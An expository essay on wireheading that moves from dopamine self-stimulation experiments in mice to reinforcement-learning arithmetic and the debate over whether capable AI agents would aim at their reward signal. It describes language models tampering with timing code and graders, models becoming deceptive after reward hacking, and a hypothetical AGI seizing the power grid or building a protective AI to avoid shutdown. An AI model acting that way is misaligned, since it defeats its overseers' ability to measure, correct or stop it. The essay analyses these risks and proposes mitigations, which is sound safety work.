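An electrode excites many kinds of cell at once, but researchers can make dopamine neurons sensitive to light and then excite them alone. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice with no other reward readily learned to press a lever for this light. The mice did not slow down the way mice pressing for food do as they get full. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice adjusted how fast they pressed.

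Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, concluded that stimulating these neurons is enough to make mice seek the stimulation compulsively. The usual test of compulsion is whether an animal carries on when the reward comes with pain. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice poked their noses into a hole to stimulate their dopamine neurons at 20 pulses a second. Then, for three days, every third stimulation came with a half-second foot shock. Some mice soon cut down, while others continued. Before the shocks began, the two groups were willing to make about the same number of pokes for a single stimulation, although they differed in how much they poked during training.

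*Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) traced the difference to stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum in the mice that persevered. Strengthening these connections in mice that had given up made them press compulsively, and weakening them in persevering mice had the opposite effect. So a mouse that seeks dopamine stimulation does not automatically become compulsive about it.

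The experiments are strong evidence that animals will work for dopamine activity even when it comes with no food, drug or other reward. They are not evidence of pleasure, because nobody measured liking, and the earlier experiments with raised dopamine found more wanting without more liking. The mice worked for stimulation at 20 pulses a second, whereas rats learned from stimulation at that rate but pressed hard for it at 50. The rate at which animals will work for stimulation may therefore depend on the species or on details such as the length of each pulse.

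### Three signals an agent could seize

A reinforcement learner could try to control three internal signals: the reward, the prediction error and the learned value. The temporal-difference rule gives a different result for each. Suppose Tom's agent learns to edit its own memory and stays in one situation while it holds one of these signals fixed. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the situation's initial value is 0.

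If the agent holds the reward at 1, the error at each step is

error = 1 + 0.9 × value − value = 1 − 0.1 × value

The value rises towards 10, which is what an endless reward of 1 per step is worth with this discount factor, and the error falls to zero. The learning rule is working properly, since it now correctly predicts the high reward the agent gets at every step.

If the agent holds the error at 1 instead, the value rises by 0.5 at every step without limit, because nothing the agent learns can reduce the error.

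| Step | Error, with reward held at 1 | Value, with reward held at 1 | Value, with error held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 9.2 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 50 |

Holding the error high would also attach value to whatever the agent was thinking about. If it was looking at the calendar on Tom's wall, the calendar could be worth 50 after 100 steps, compared with 1 for Tom's health. If the agent then released the signal, ordinary learning would halve the calendar's value each time the agent saw it and got nothing. The value would fall below 1 after six sightings, and the agent would pursue calendars until then. Redish's model of addiction is a milder case, in which a drug keeps the error from falling below a small minimum.

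Stimulating dopamine neurons with light is the closest thing in animals to an agent pursuing the signal itself, if those neurons carry the prediction error. Rossi's mice fit this idea in one respect, since they did not tire of the stimulation as they would have tired of food. But they adjusted their pressing to the number of presses required, which Rossi and colleagues took as a sign that the mice were aiming for a certain rate of stimulation. If the lever's value had been growing without limit, they would probably have pressed as fast as they could. Rats also showed normal blocking with cocaine, which is another reason to doubt that value grows forever in real brains.

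The agent could also hold the learned value of every situation at 10. Suppose that helping Tom is normally worth 3 and watching television 1, and that the agent chooses between two options with the probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × difference in value))

The agent would normally help Tom 98% of the time, but with both options at 10 the difference is 0, so it would help him only half the time. Any other option at 10, including walking off the roof, would look just as good. Byrnes describes the same problem in terms of valence. If valence is stuck at a very positive setting, the brain has no reason to drop any thought for a better one, and planning becomes impossible.

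The agent would also have to keep the value from falling. If no reward arrived, the error at each step would be 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and ordinary learning would lower the value.

If liking corresponds to reward, as Tomasik suggests, only seizing the reward would resemble lasting pleasure. An agent that forced its own prediction error upwards would be more like someone in the grip of a craving, and one that had all its values at 10 would have lost its preferences. So if an agent understood its own design and wanted any of these signals, it would have most reason to seize the reward.

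### Whether the agent would want the signal

In the essay that introduced his example of the rubbish-collecting agent, Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, so even a clever agent need not pursue the signal itself. Textbooks often suggest otherwise by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward. In Turner's account, someone who enjoys a slice of pizza with friends was probably thinking about the friends, the way to the shop and the slice in front of them, so the reward strengthens those thoughts. It strengthens the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if the person was already thinking it.

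One common reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. He adds that natural selection for reproductive fitness did not produce animals that aim at fitness, a point Yudkowsky also made about rats.

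Another reply relies on mathematical proofs that some learning algorithms eventually learn the behaviour that brings the most reward. Turner notes that these proofs assume the agent tries everything often enough. A person who learned that way would eventually cross the world to get the most rewarding drug. Real people avoid trying it, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

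He accepts that reward can become a goal. If an agent already makes decisions in order to get reward, reward will strengthen that habit, and he thinks some people do care about reward for its own sake. He even suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for agents that plan. His human example is his own indifference to cocaine, which he has read about but never tried. He quotes the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who compares two ways to attach a scoring box to an agent. If the agent predicts what number the box will show and tries to make it high, it will be willing to tamper with the box. If the agent uses the box to score its plans, it will score the plan "tamper with the box" using the box as it is now, and the plan will not score well. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI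 would be closer to the second kind, except that reward would keep adjusting the box.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which makes an agent want more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, which makes it want nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak kind, and he expects the same of an AGI that learns as people do, for three reasons.

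Timing is one reason an agent might not learn to want the reward signal itself. If credit goes mainly to whatever comes slightly before a prediction error, the signal arrives too late to get much of it. Another reason is blocking, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns that candy predicts a certain good feeling. Years later the same person learns that certain brain signals predict it too, but by then the feeling is no surprise, so there is no prediction error left to make the signals attractive. Byrnes also thinks the brain may favour simple predictors that depend directly on the senses over abstract ones, though he is unsure how this works.

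"Finders keepers" protects an agent only as long as the signal and the outcome occur together. Suppose Tom's agent values his health at 1 and the idea "my reward signal is high" at 0. As in the earlier example, each concept's value moves by a quarter of the error. On ordinary good days the agent expects 1 and gets 1, so nothing changes. Then a software fault sets the reward to 1 on a day when Tom is ill. The agent expected 0, so the value of the signal rises to 0.25. After the next good day, the value of Tom's health is 0.94 and that of the signal is 0.19, which is a weak wireheading drive. If a fault and a good day kept alternating, after ten rounds the signal's value would be 0.73 and that of Tom's health only 0.35. Updating learned value too much is most dangerous here because no outcome can predict the reward better than the reward signal itself.

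### The case that capable agents aim at reward

Seth Herd, the former Leabra researcher, thinks Turner's argument applies only to simple agents that act on trained habits. An agent that plans will imagine the consequences of its actions and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. Herd thinks people already do this, but badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates a life full of rewarding experiences. Herd suggests they refuse because they vividly picture the distress of the families they would leave behind, and this one unpleasant prediction outweighs many pleasant ones. A more capable agent would add up its predictions more accurately and choose reward more often.

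One reader replied that plenty of very rational people choose against their own pleasure when it conflicts with something they hold dear. On this view, a person can adopt a goal because it satisfies some need and keep caring about it after it stops doing so. Herd's explanation of why people refuse the experience machine is also hard to test, since any refusal can count as a miscalculated attempt to get reward. He says he isn't sure how anyone would test the question in people.

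Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make a more formal argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, because its reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would have little reason to favour the first hypothesis, and could easily test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Once it learned that this worked, it would aim to control what the camera saw.

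This argument is sound for the kind of agent it describes. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computing power, would seize its reward signal. But he questions whether AIXI is a good guide to real agents, and suggests that the answer may depend on how much of their thinking consists of searching through possible plans as they go.

The disagreement is about what an agent uses to score its plans. Cohen's and Herd's agents use their whole understanding of the world to predict how much reward will arrive. Byrnes's agent uses its learned value, which has changed only through experience of reward. The table uses made-up numbers to show how the two methods would score a choice for Tom's agent when it has read about its own reward signal but never interfered with it.

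| Plan | Reward the agent predicts | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Help Tom | 1 | 1 |
| Set the reward signal to its maximum | 10 | 0.1 |

An agent that scored plans by predicted reward would choose to set the reward signal itself, while one that scored them by learned value would choose to help Tom, though both would know the same facts. Engineers could build either, so an agent's intelligence alone does not determine which one it would choose.

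Human behaviour mostly supports Byrnes's side for a brain-like AGI, since people who read about cocaine rarely begin to crave it. But most drug users had only heard about a drug before they first tried it, so knowledge evidently has some influence, though friends or curiosity may have mattered more than predicted pleasure. Experience of a reward isn't always necessary either, since the rats in the salt experiment wanted salt before they had ever enjoyed it. But they had innate circuits that score salt. To want its reward signal in the same way, an agent would need a circuit that scored the thought "my reward signal is high", and engineers would have no reason to build one. A brain-like AGI would therefore probably have a weak drive to wirehead by default, which could become strong if it ever experienced triggering its own signal.

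Language models provide some evidence that trained systems can aim at their scores. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models, asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the code that timed it or copied an answer the grader had already worked out. Anthropic researchers found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that after a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other situations. These findings show that a model can learn to pursue a passing grade at the expense of the task. They are weaker evidence about a brain-like AGI, because a language model learns from vast amounts of human writing before it receives any reward. It already has concepts of grading and cheating that credit can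 go to, whereas a brain-like agent starts with no concepts. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that his original argument had overlooked this. A passing grade is also closer to a cue than to the signal inside the learner. In ordinary use a language model usually receives no reward, so tampering with a timer does not give it one.

### Why a wireheading agent could be dangerous

Byrnes thinks an AGI that wanted to wirehead could be dangerous before it did so. While wireheading, it might be useless but harmless, like a person in the middle of a drug high, who is usually in no state to plot against anyone. But if it considered wireheading beforehand, it would foresee that people would notice, shut it down and repair the fault. It would do better to first take control of its surroundings or the power grid, or build another AI to protect it. People with addictions also plan a great deal between doses.

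The value of this protection to the agent depends on its discount factor. Suppose the agent holds its reward at 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, wireheading forever is worth 10, but wireheading for five steps before people stop it is worth only 4.1. Preventing them from intervening is therefore worth 5.9, more than the five steps themselves. With a discount factor of 0.5, the two values are 2 and 1.94, so preventing the intervention is worth only 0.06. An agent that cared only about the next few moments would have little reason to prepare for intervention, but it would also be of little use for work that takes months.

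Which signal the agent pursues matters here too. An agent that held only its reward high could still tell a good plan from a bad one, so it could keep defending itself while it wireheaded. If it held every learned value high, it would be helpless as soon as it started wireheading, and all the danger would come from what it did to prepare.

Cohen and colleagues expect the worst outcome from an agent that aims only at reward. Even if its signal were very secure, the agent could always use more energy to make losing it slightly less likely, and people need some of that energy to grow food. This would matter only if the agent were much more capable than people and cared about nothing else.

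An agent with a weak drive would weigh the signal against its other goals. Herd points out that it would have to do a lot of planning before it could wirehead safely, and any concern it had for people would also influence that planning. He therefore doubts that wireheading will decide whether an AGI turns out to be dangerous. He may be right about an agent whose other goals are good, but a weak drive could be enough to make it try the signal when doing so didn't interfere with its other goals, for example overnight while Tom slept. Each try would raise the value of the signal, as the software fault did. Byrnes also thinks an agent with a weak drive might change itself into one with a strong drive.

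### Keeping the agent away from the signal

The order in which the agent learns things could offer some protection. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing the button would do to it, just as parents keep drugs away from small children. By then the agent would have goals that wireheading would damage, so it would have a reason to avoid the button. This works only if the agent acquires good goals in the meantime and no fault exposes it to the signal early.

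Engineers could also give credit only to thoughts that came shortly before the reward, so that the feeling of the reward itself would gain little value. Byrnes expects this to weaken the drive to pursue the signal but not remove it. A thought such as "my reward signal is about to rise" would come early enough to get credit, and an agent that could predict its own rewards would often have such thoughts.

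One of Byrnes's readers suggested leaving the reward signal out of the inputs to the agent's world-model. People are aware of feeling good, which suggests that the brain supplies something like the signal to the parts that model the world, but an AGI need not work that way. If it had no concept of its reward signal, the learning process could not assign credit to that concept. The reader accepted that the protection would fail if the agent looked at its own running code. The agent could also work out that it had a reward signal by reading about reinforcement learning, or by noticing that its preferences changed after certain events.

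Byrnes suggests letting the agent form a concept of its reward and then finding that concept with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the parts of a trained system represent. Engineers would then fix the concept's value at neutral so that no experience could make it attractive. Finding every version of the concept would be difficult, because an agent could think of its reward as a feeling, as a number at a location in memory, or as the output of a piece of code. An engineer who fixed the value of one version might miss the others.

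Even if engineers could completely stop the agent from thinking about its reward signal, that would not be enough if some action could change the signal directly. The mice that pressed a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons did not know what a dopamine neuron was. They learned to press the lever because it got the credit for the stimulation. Similarly, if Tom's agent happened to run a command that raised its reward, it could come to want to run that command without learning why it was good. Engineers would therefore also have to keep the agent from gaining access to the signal, and this would get harder as the agent became more capable.
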